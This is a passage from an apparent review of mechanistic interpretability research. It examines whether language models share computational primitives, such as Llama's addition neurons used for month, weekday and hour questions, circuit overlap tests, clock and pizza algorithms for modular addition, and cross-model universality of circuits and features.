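Feucht and colleagues found that Llama answers questions about months with ordinary addition rather than a separate mechanism for the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so Llama could instead move six places around the circle of months. Going past December should then be no harder than stopping before it. But Llama got every months question right when the answer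 fell within the same year, and only 55% right when the count went past December.

#### Finding the calculation

They located the calculation with distributed alignment search. This is a form of the interchange intervention described earlier, but it swaps only part of an activation. If $h_o$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h_c$ the one on a contrasting prompt, the new activation is

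$$h = h_o + R R^\top (h_c - h_o).$$

The columns of $R$ are a few directions that the search learns. Suppose the original question asks about two months after April and the contrasting question asks about six months after October. If the directions hold only the starting month, the swap should make Llama answer "December", two months after October.

Feucht and colleagues searched each task separately for the starting point, the number of steps and the answer, using at most 16 of 4,096 directions. They tested these directions on prompt pairs not used in the search. In the calendar tasks, swapping either input worked 93–99% of the time at the last token, just before the MLP block in layer 18. Just after that block, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked 85–98% of the time across the calendar tasks. The model produced the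 answer to plain addition in the same place, although the two inputs were harder to swap separately.

The directions for the answer also overlapped between tasks far more than random sets of directions did. This shows that the tasks use the same part of the network, but they might still use different calculations there, since one MLP block can perform many.

#### Exchanging the sums

To check, Feucht and colleagues swapped answers between tasks. When they patched the answer to `6+8=` into a months question, using the directions found for the two tasks, Llama tended to answer "February". For months, patching worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without it. Across all three calendar tasks, it worked at least 40% of the time.

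The reverse exchange, patching from the August question into a plain sum, made Llama answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never the name of a month. Across months questions, more than 60% of exchanges gave the expected sum, counting those that were 100 too high. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but questions with those sums produced different numbers, so Llama hadn't yet converted the sum to a month. Even when Llama had answered the months question wrongly, the exchange gave the correct sum 63% of the time, so for many of these questions the mistake must come later, when Llama converts the sum.

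As programs, the tasks might look like this:

```
addition    add a b
months      to_month (add n (number m))
weekdays    to_day (add n (number d))
hours       to_hour (add n (number h))
```

All four programs call `add`, although a question about months doesn't obviously need decimal arithmetic. A library learner might also try to merge the last three programs into one function that takes the cycle length as an argument. Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse how Llama turns a sum back into a month, day or hour, so it is unclear whether Llama uses the same conversion step for all three or a separate one for each.

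#### Adding on several circles

Llama does use circles for this addition, but they suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. A number has a position on each of several circles. On a circle of length 10, for instance, 14 is in the same place as 4 and 24, while on a circle of length 2 it is with all the other even numbers. To find these positions, called Fourier features, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict

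$$\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

from the model's activations, where $n$ is the sum and $T$ is the length of the circle. They found strong signals at lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

They trained the probes only on plain addition, then used them to change answers in the calendar tasks. Setting the features to the values for 6 made Llama tend to answer "June" to any months question. The features had to be ten times their usual size, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including the one about three months after January. The later layers probably also rely on other information.

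Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write mostly in the directions for the answer. For plain addition they found 28, or 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP block. All the neurons they found for months and weekdays were among these 28, as were 25 of the 26 for hours.

Each neuron works with one circle, and the neurons for that circle together compute the sum on it. When Llama computes the time four hours after 18:00, the neurons for the circle of length 5 together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two neurons compute whether the sum is odd or even, and ablating only those two makes Llama more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

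The table gives accuracy after ablating either the 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP block. The calendar questions go no further than one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The 28 neurons clearly account for most of this block's contribution to all four tasks. The list is probably incomplete, because Feucht and colleagues chose the cutoff by eye, and plain addition with only these neurons fails mostly on large numbers. The ablations cover only questions that require addition, so they don't show whether the neurons have other uses.

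The evidence is weakest for weekdays. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekdays into addition, the sums came out four too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But their steering experiments worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. The ablations still show that weekday questions depend on the addition neurons, but the exchanges are less convincing than those for months because the researchers chose the numbering after seeing the results.

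### Parts that every task needs

Two tasks can share a component because they use the same algorithm, or because nearly everything the model does depends on that component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) argue that earlier studies of overlap, including Merullo et al., Lan et al. and Mondorf et al., didn't separate these explanations. They propose two further tests for a circuit. The first is consistency, meaning that mostly the same components matter on different examples of a task. The second is specificity, meaning that ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does.

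They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of parts with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear for at least half of its examples. If $S$ is this circuit and $C_i$ is the set of parts for example $i$, consistency is the average of

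$$\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. The gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \text{average of } \Delta_A^B \text{ over the other tasks } B.$$

A gap of zero means that a task's own circuit matters no more to it than other tasks' circuits do. The results depended heavily on the size of the parts.

| Parts | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
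|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

These figures come from EAP-IG, the gradient-based discovery method mentioned earlier. A second method, relevance patching, gave a similar contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing ablated activations with averages instead of zeros didn't change the conclusions.

#### Why large components overlap

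Some of the overlap between the larger components is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. A circuit for one example contains 24 components, and for addition nearly all of these are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, and a model without any MLP blocks would fail at almost everything. The near-zero gap is therefore only weak evidence against the result for names and colours, which counted attention heads alone.

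But Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. The exception was addition, where the exclusive components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition and only 25% on the other tasks. This fits well with a dedicated addition mechanism like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, although Li and Subramani studied different models and larger parts.

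Their comparison of discovery methods is a more serious problem for the catalogue. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. If two papers used different methods, a small overlap between their circuits is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. If they used the same method, some of the overlap may come from the kinds of components that method tends to select.

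#### Why small parts vary

For a single example in Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% contains about 24,000 neurons. Many of the lower-ranked ones probably matter very little, and including them would make circuits look inconsistent. However, smaller neuron circuits were inconsistent too.

Circuits made of autoencoder features also had low consistency. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features and found an average consistency of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Component circuits reached at least 91% on every task. Using a dictionary four times larger didn't make the feature circuits more consistent. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed 28.3% more of the task's original accuracy than ablating another task's circuit did, close to the 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits, which would make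 them easier to describe.

Results on the indirect-object task suggest one reason for the inconsistency. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the most important features for each example made the correct name much less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from sentence to sentence.

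This is roughly what one would expect if the features hold values, like the "Texas" group in the attribution graphs, and the model applies the same operation to different names. A library learner that required the same features every time would keep the template but miss the copying.

#### The parts common to all six tasks

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which Li and Subramani didn't analyse further. The other three are attention heads.

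- One head puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. Heads often do this when they have nothing useful to read, a pattern called an attention sink.
- Another puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. It pays particular attention to the digits in sums, the names in indirect-object sentences, and the words "true" and "false" in logic problems.
- The last divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and tends to attend to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

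The head that reads digits, names and truth values might perform a general operation, such as fetching whatever the question is about. But attention patterns show only where a head reads. Researchers would also need to know what it copies and how later components use its output before giving it a name in a library. The head that mostly attends to the start marker could still be important to the network, but including it in every program would barely help readers see how the tasks are alike.

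### What overlap has to show

Before treating shared components as a shared primitive, researchers should compare the overlap with a baseline. Overlap between random sets of components is too low a baseline, as the string-editing circuits show. A better one is the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, found with the same method and similar in size and composition. Researchers should also count shared heads and shared MLP blocks separately, because models have so few MLP blocks that large circuits can hardly avoid sharing them.

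The shared components must also have the same function in both tasks, with matching inputs and outputs. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most important heads for the indirect-object task with the ten most important for Colored Objects in larger versions of GPT-2. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none were in GPT-2 XL. Yet in GPT-2 XL, four of the heads on the indirect-object list also act as mover heads in Colored Objects, though they aren't among the most important heads for that task. A larger model may have several heads for the same operation, and a library of primitives should include that operation even if different tasks mostly rely on different heads.

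The most demanding test is to swap the component's output between tasks and predict the result. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, show why it is useful to go beyond ablation. They selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated symbols, then tested the same heads on questions about which of two claims had more supporting reports. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers, which is good evidence that the heads matter in both tasks. But when they patched heads in the second task, they used activations from other prompts of that task, so they didn't test whether the heads carry the same signal in both.

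The exchanges between months and addition do test this. They move a sum from one task to the other, and the answer changes to the one the shared algorithm predicts. This is the strongest candidate here for a library, at least for Llama-3.1-8B.

A failed exchange wouldn't rule out a shared operation, since two tasks can use the same operation but encode its inputs differently. The weekday sums that came out four too high may be an example. A library could handle the difference by converting the inputs before `add`, but researchers would have to choose the conversion using one set of questions and test it on another.

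## Whether different models arrive at the same parts

Llama-3.1-8B seems to use one adding mechanism for several tasks, but a library of primitives would be much more useful if other models contained the same operations. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They found neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns in four image-recognition networks of different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two features can be highly correlated without being the same. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would often be active on the same pictures.

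*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. The strong form holds that models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. The weak form holds that models follow common principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. For circuits written as programs, the weak form means that networks use the same small set of operations but choose and combine them differently. A shared library requires only the weak form, because operations such as `previous` and `match` can shorten two programs that call them in different orders.

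### Group operations

Chughtai and colleagues tested both forms on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. For example, the 120 ways to reorder five cards form a group, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two elements, $a$ and $b$, and has to predict their combination, $ab$.

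Mathematicians can write the elements of a group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. Such a scheme is a representation, $\rho$. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, and score each possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big).$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When $c$ is the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. A group has several basic representations, and a network can add the scores from more than one.

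They trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. In the network they studied most closely, deleting the product $\rho(ab)$ for the main representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But the networks learned different representations. Across 50 seeds on the five-card group, the networks most often used two representations, though some used more, and which ones they used varied. This is evidence for the weak form and against the strong form. In a library, the algorithm could be a single function, `compose r a b`, with the representation `r` as an argument.

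Later work disputed the algorithm itself. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. Those networks used cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of elements, such as all the reorderings that put one particular card on top. More than one description can fit a network very well, as with the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined.

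### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is one of these group operations, and the most familiar example is a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Earlier researchers had found that small transformers add this way by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use a different method.

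The familiar method, called the clock, has to multiply parts of the two inputs together, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction, closer to the centre, and that of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock face, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can therefore compute the sum from the line that the midpoint falls on.

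If $w$ sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle, the two algorithms score a possible answer $c$ as follows:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza formula is smallest when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with six.

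Zhong and colleagues first trained two one-layer transformers. The one with ordinary attention learned the clock, and the one with attention fixed to read equally from every position learned the pizza. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the second network's scores on each of its three main circles, compared with 75% for the clock formula. They then trained many networks with attention strengths between these extremes. The networks generally learned pizzas when attention was weak and clocks when it was strong, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn clocks.

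Both algorithms were less common than these results suggest. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and the share fell to 10%, 12% and 6% with two, three and four layers. The test for circles was strict, so some of the remaining networks may have arranged the numbers in near-circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how those networks add.

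McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which remainders can identify a number. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime modulus like 59 can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, so the networks use an approximate version. Each neuron is active on a set of answers that lie near each other on one circle, and the right answer is the one that fits best on all the circles. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, with one to four layers. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

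Whether this restores universality depends on the level of detail. As programs, the two algorithms might look like this:

```
clock    score c (add_angles (circle k a) (circle k b))
pizza    score c (double_angle (average (circle k a) (circle k b)))
```

The two programs share `circle` and `score` but differ in their middle steps. A coarser language could give both programs the same name, but readers could no longer tell from it that a pizza network is weakest on opposite pairs. Keeping the middle steps separate seems better for a library meant partly to predict failures.

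### One task across sizes and training

The best evidence that a language-model circuit recurs comes from Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Each model has 154 snapshots taken during its training on 300 billion tokens. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in the snapshots of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks: indirect objects, date ranges, gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement.

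The relevant kinds of heads appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads then changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which maps an item in a series to the next one, such as "Thursday" to "Friday", lost this function late in training just as another head began to perform it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed steady.

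Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had also changed by examining the three main steps of the indirect-object circuit: detecting the repeated name, redirecting the name movers and choosing the answer. For each step, they compared the effect of ablating the heads that should be responsible with the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even while individual heads changed functions, and were also high in the larger models.

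So in this family the kinds of operation lasted longer than the heads that performed them, as the weak form predicts. But a share of 50% means that heads the account doesn't mention produce half of the effect, and Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability on only one task.

The models also differ. Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads for this task, while the larger models do. All the Pythia circuits include heads that make repeated words less likely, which helps because the wrong name is the repeated one. In GPT-2 small, similar heads make the right name less likely. A library could describe both with one `suppress` function, but the programs would call it on different names. Differences like this may partly explain why Congruity scores between GPT-2 and Pythia models are so low.

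### The same tasks in other families

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models from different training pipelines: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu grouped attention heads by where they attend, then ablated each group. The table gives the group whose removal reduced accuracy most, with the loss in percentage points. In the last task, the model reads where two people live and must name one person's city.

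| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous-token, 82 | S-inhibition, 32 | Name movers, 18 |
| Later year in a date range | Date heads, 69 | No group above 1 | Previous-token, 6 |
| Next item in a series | Successor, 38 | Successor, 81 | Previous-token, 58 |
| Person's city | City heads, 16 | Previous-token, 32 | Previous-token, 38 |

Removing random heads from the same layers of OLMo lowered its score on the series task by 58 points, so most of the 81-point loss isn't specific to successor heads. In Pythia, removing the first set of city heads that Xu selected raised accuracy by 37 points. The 16-point loss comes from removing a second set, which excluded heads that attend mainly to the start of the text.

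Xu concludes that the kind of head responsible for a task differs between models. This is strong evidence against the strong form, but much weaker against a shared set of operations. Ablating only Pythia's name movers raised accuracy on indirect objects by 7 points, while ablating only its S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Ablating both lowered it by 53 and made the wrong name score higher than the right one, so the name movers matter when the S-inhibition heads are missing. In OLMoE, removing S-inhibition heads barely affected accuracy but cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95 logits. All three models may therefore contain the familiar operations but rely on them to different degrees.

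Comparisons with earlier work are less certain. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the other on only 57% of indirect-object sentences, against 99.3% in the original study, so the prompts or the scoring probably differ substantially. Even small changes to the prompts can matter. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often fails on another version in the same model. When a study compares two models on different prompts, the effect of the prompts could easily look like a difference between the models.

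*Beyond Patching* (2026) compares how tasks group together instead of looking for particular heads. Tasks that shared circuits in GPT-2 small also did so in Pythia-160M, except that linking people to professions was grouped with gendered pronouns only in GPT-2. The layers matched less closely, and one set of nine heads in Pythia had no significant effect on any task. In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), circuits for modular arithmetic were 52–82% similar across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline from unrelated tasks.

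### Counting down to the end

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) describe a mechanism that seems to serve several tasks within one model and to recur in another. They first gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts like "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always gets the length exactly right when asked for up to ten words, and is typically off by fewer than four words when asked for 24.

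To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers used pairs of prompts that asked for different lengths but produced the same opening words. For example, when the model had written five words of a ten-word sentence, they replaced its activation at the prompt token "-word" with the one from a prompt asking for six words. If that activation holds the target length, the model should now predict "telescope" as the sixth and final word. The replacement had this effect from about layer 4 up to layer 18 and almost none after that, which suggests that heads in layer 18 read the length and pass it on.

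Three heads in that layer have noticeably large outputs from the "-word" token. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle, and the third right at the end. Their combined output rises smoothly as the end approaches, whatever the target length. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. The patching supports the layer and the token, but the evidence for these particular heads is the size and timing of their outputs, not ablation.

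#### Lengths that nobody states

A model often has to infer the length. The researchers wrote prompts with two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third that the model had to finish. They then replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model usually ended the third string at about the shorter length, almost as reliably as when it had seen only short strings. The activations at the closing marks therefore encode the length that the model uses.

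The model also stores stated and inferred lengths in similar ways. The researchers compared the keys that the countdown heads read in requests for sentences, in random strings and in DNA sequences. Longer targets in one setting matched longer targets in another, and the relationship was nearly linear ($r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97). The slopes differ because the lengths are in different units, such as words and characters.

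To find more uses, they built a probe from layer 18's attention output near the end of the requested sentences. They ran it on 10,000 text samples and 5,000 chat conversations. A language model summarised the passages where the probe was most active, and the researchers chose examples that interested them:

- tweets quoted in news articles, which have a length limit
- DNA sequences of equal length
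- SHA-256 hashes, which always have 64 characters
- a requested series of coin tosses
- haikus
- numbers rounded to a given length
- table cells padded to the same width.

These examples are good leads, but they don't show how often the probe is active for other reasons. A probe also can't show that the model uses the signal. The researchers ran a patching test only on the repeated strings, and the probe's DNA examples prompted them to study that setting.

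A library could include this as a function, `remaining length position`, with a different way of finding the length for each task. The primitive would be useful because the tasks otherwise have little in common.

#### The same geometry in Claude

The evidence from a second model concerns the geometry of keys and queries. In Llama, the keys for different target lengths lie along a curve, as do the queries for different positions in the string. The curves line up so that, for two of the three heads, the query at position 20 most closely matches the key for a target length of about 20. The third head matches earlier positions to longer targets, which fits its activity early in the sentence. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same arrangement in 2025 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, where it helps the model decide when to start a new line in fixed-width text.

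Both models also show a ripple, in which the match weakens as position and length move apart and then strengthens slightly. The earlier study explained the ripple as a result of fitting a long curve into few dimensions, so any model that stores lengths compactly might show it, even if the rest of its circuit is different. The geometry is good evidence that both models compare a position with a target in a similar way, but it doesn't establish that they find the target or use the result in the same way. A natural next test would be to give Llama the line-wrapping task and ablate the three heads.

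### Features across architectures

Researchers can also compare models without choosing a task, by matching the features that sparse autoencoders find. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba carries a running summary of the text from token to token instead of using attention heads. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens.

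| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with a new autoencoder | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture therefore made hardly more difference than changing the seed. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no match between the two models. The features that matched most closely were mostly simple ones that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Both models split text into the same tokens, so these features are bound to match, and they reveal little about how the models compute. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

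The same study has more direct evidence about operations. The researchers used patching to trace how Mamba completes a repeated phrase. They found that, like a transformer, it joins each token to the one before, stores the pair, and looks it up when the first token returns. The main difference is that Mamba stores the pair one position later. This is the best example of an operation that recurs without the same kind of component, although the researchers compared the mechanisms by eye.

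Feature matching is seriously limited because autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on the same part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, and only 30% of the features matched. Some claims of similarity between models therefore look too strong. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reports that 99.98% of the features in a Mamba model lie near the top of an alignment scale when compared with Pythia-70M. Since two autoencoders trained on one model can match far less than this, the scale is probably too lenient to separate similar features from identical ones.

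*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) avoids matching by training one dictionary for four models at once: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own translation into and out of the dictionary. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variation in the activations as separate dictionaries did, and people could add new models later without changing the features or their descriptions. Because the training rewards agreement, this doesn't prove that the models would have the same features without that reward. But each model still activated largely the same features when run alone. A dictionary like this could give programs from different models common names for the values they handle, which library learning would need before it could compare the operations.

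### Looking for what is already known

Most studies of recurrence start with a known mechanism, which may make models look more alike than they are. Tigges and colleagues chose their tasks partly because earlier work gave clues about how models solve them. Seth and colleagues tested CircuitKIT on six model families with the indirect-object and date-range tasks, and chose the indirect-object task as one whose circuit is "architecture-independent in principle". Testing more families on the same two tasks adds evidence about those tasks, but it can't show how much of a new model consists of unfamiliar operations.

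The tests for each kind of head are biased in the same way because they measure how well a head fits an existing description. A head that does something new gets no label, and the best-scoring head may not fit the description at all. In Xu's search for successor heads, which should attend mainly to the current item, the top candidate in Pythia put 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on the current one. Ablation can show that such a head matters, but not that it performs the expected function.

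Research on modular addition shows how two different algorithms can be mistaken for one. The clock algorithm was already well supported when Zhong and colleagues studied slightly different networks. They noticed the pizza algorithm because they checked predictions of the clock algorithm that turned out to be wrong for some of these networks, such as how the scores depend on the difference between the two inputs. If they had only looked for numbers arranged in a circle, they would have classified both kinds of network as clocks.

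This problem affects the countdown study less, because its researchers started with one task and used a probe to look for others. But Gurnee and Ameisen had also worked on the line-wrapping study, so they knew which geometry to look for. The problem affects the programs that Huang and colleagues decompiled even less, because the method didn't need a description of the circuit in advance. On the simplest tasks, networks with different seeds still produced the same program.

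Library learning could test the weak form more directly. Researchers could learn a library from circuits in one model family, then measure how much it shortens circuits from another. They would have to choose the second set of circuits without checking for familiar mechanisms, and count the ones that the library can't shorten. They should also try a library built from unrelated programs in the same base language, because some of the shortening may come from the language rather than from anything the models share.

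## What goes wrong when people choose the primitives

Researchers decide which behaviours to study, which operations the base language contains, what counts as a match between a network and a program, and what to call the result. In each decision, they can introduce a familiar operation into the library even though the network does something else. Such errors are easy to miss because readers find a library of familiar operations convincing.

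### Event operators that came with the data

It would matter less who chose the primitives if a library learner arrived at the same ones without help. *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (Balogh, 2026) reports such a result for everyday events, not neural circuits. In 1972, Roger Schank proposed that all human events are built from about eleven primitive actions, such as ATRANS, a transfer of possession, and PTRANS, a change of place. Balogh gave a learner modelled on DreamCoder four generic operators, which add a fact, remove it, change its value, or move it from one person to another. The learner turned these into more specific operators, four of which correspond to Schank's actions.

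The study doesn't establish that compression finds human primitives. Each event in the data lists the facts that hold before and after it, such as "John has book", and every fact uses a ready-made relation like `has`, `location` or `knows`. The learner makes new operators mainly by fixing the relation in a generic operator. An operator that moves a `has` fact becomes ATRANS, and one that changes a `location` fact becomes PTRANS. So whoever wrote the relations had already separated possession from place. The first set of events also came from 14 templates that Balogh had labelled largely with Schank's categories.

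The other checks are weaker evidence for the learned library than they seem. Both the learned library and the four generic operators can describe every event. On 400 unseen events from ATOMIC, a collection of commonsense knowledge, the learned library took 29.6 bits per event and the generic operators took 29.7. Schank's actions took only 27.6, but this result is hard to interpret because Balogh coded only seven of the eleven actions, and those seven explained about 10% of the events. In a separate comparison on ATOMIC, a library learned from short stories took 35.7 bits per event, the same as the generic operators.

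But the study shows how the data and the base language can determine the primitives. In the template events, the most common operator added a `knows` fact and made up 24% of uses. In ATOMIC, it made up 1%, and the most common operators changed what a person wants, feels or is. The software that converted ATOMIC into facts had created the relations `wants`, `feels` and `is`. Starting with two generic operators instead of four also gave a different library, which described the template events in a bit less per event.

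The catalogue of circuits has the same weakness. If most of its entries involve names and repeated phrases, matching and copying will look like the basis of all computation. Researchers also tend to keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly. This is reasonable because wrong answers may involve components unrelated to the task. But a tidy algorithm proposed to explain the model also gives the right answers on those prompts, so this selection removes many of the inputs on which the model and the algorithm might differ.

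Every study has to start with some tasks, and a library only needs to cover the tasks its makers say it covers. That seems a fair defence, provided they also report how often each primitive is useful on tasks nobody chose with it in mind.

### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

An operation in the base language can also hide what a network does. Most people would readily include `add`, for example. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts like `226-68=` and concluded that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

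In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of these 16 blocks were enough for most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No neuron determines the answer alone. When the answer is 158, for example, many neurons each raise its logit slightly, and it ends up with the highest logit.

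To test this account, they sorted the neurons by heuristic and ablated one heuristic at a time. On prompts that fit the heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on other prompts. They then chose neurons separately for each prompt, taking them only from heuristics that should apply to it. Ablating these neurons lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number from heuristics that shouldn't apply.

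When the model got a prompt wrong, Nikankin and colleagues found more applicable neurons on average than when it got one right, but together those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the right answer. An `add` primitive can't describe this kind of failure because it always returns the correct sum.

Even so, `add` might well get a better compression score than the heuristics. Suppose a model gets 5% of sums wrong. Marking the wrong ones among 1,000 test sums takes about 286 bits, while describing 3,200 neurons at only ten bits each takes 32,000. The heuristics could score better only on a much larger test, and only if they predicted which sums the model gets wrong. There are about 500,000 sums of two whole numbers that total 1,000 or less, and marking errors in 5% of those would take more than 140,000 bits.

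The best argument for keeping `add` is an experiment on months and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues moved a sum from one task to another and got the answer that ordinary addition predicts. Many small rules can jointly produce a number that later layers use as a single value. A library could therefore keep `add` as a description of inputs and outputs, with a separate, messier account of the steps between them.

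That account would also depend on a vocabulary someone chose. Feucht and colleagues describe the steps with circles of different lengths, and Nikankin and colleagues describe them with ranges and remainders. A circle of length 2 and a test for even numbers both record whether a number is even. Nikankin and colleagues regard circular features as only part of the mechanism, but they also acknowledge that they defined their heuristics by looking for patterns people can recognise. They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if its overlap with that heuristic exceeded 60%, and 9% of the most important neurons didn't fit any.

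### Maps that can match almost anything

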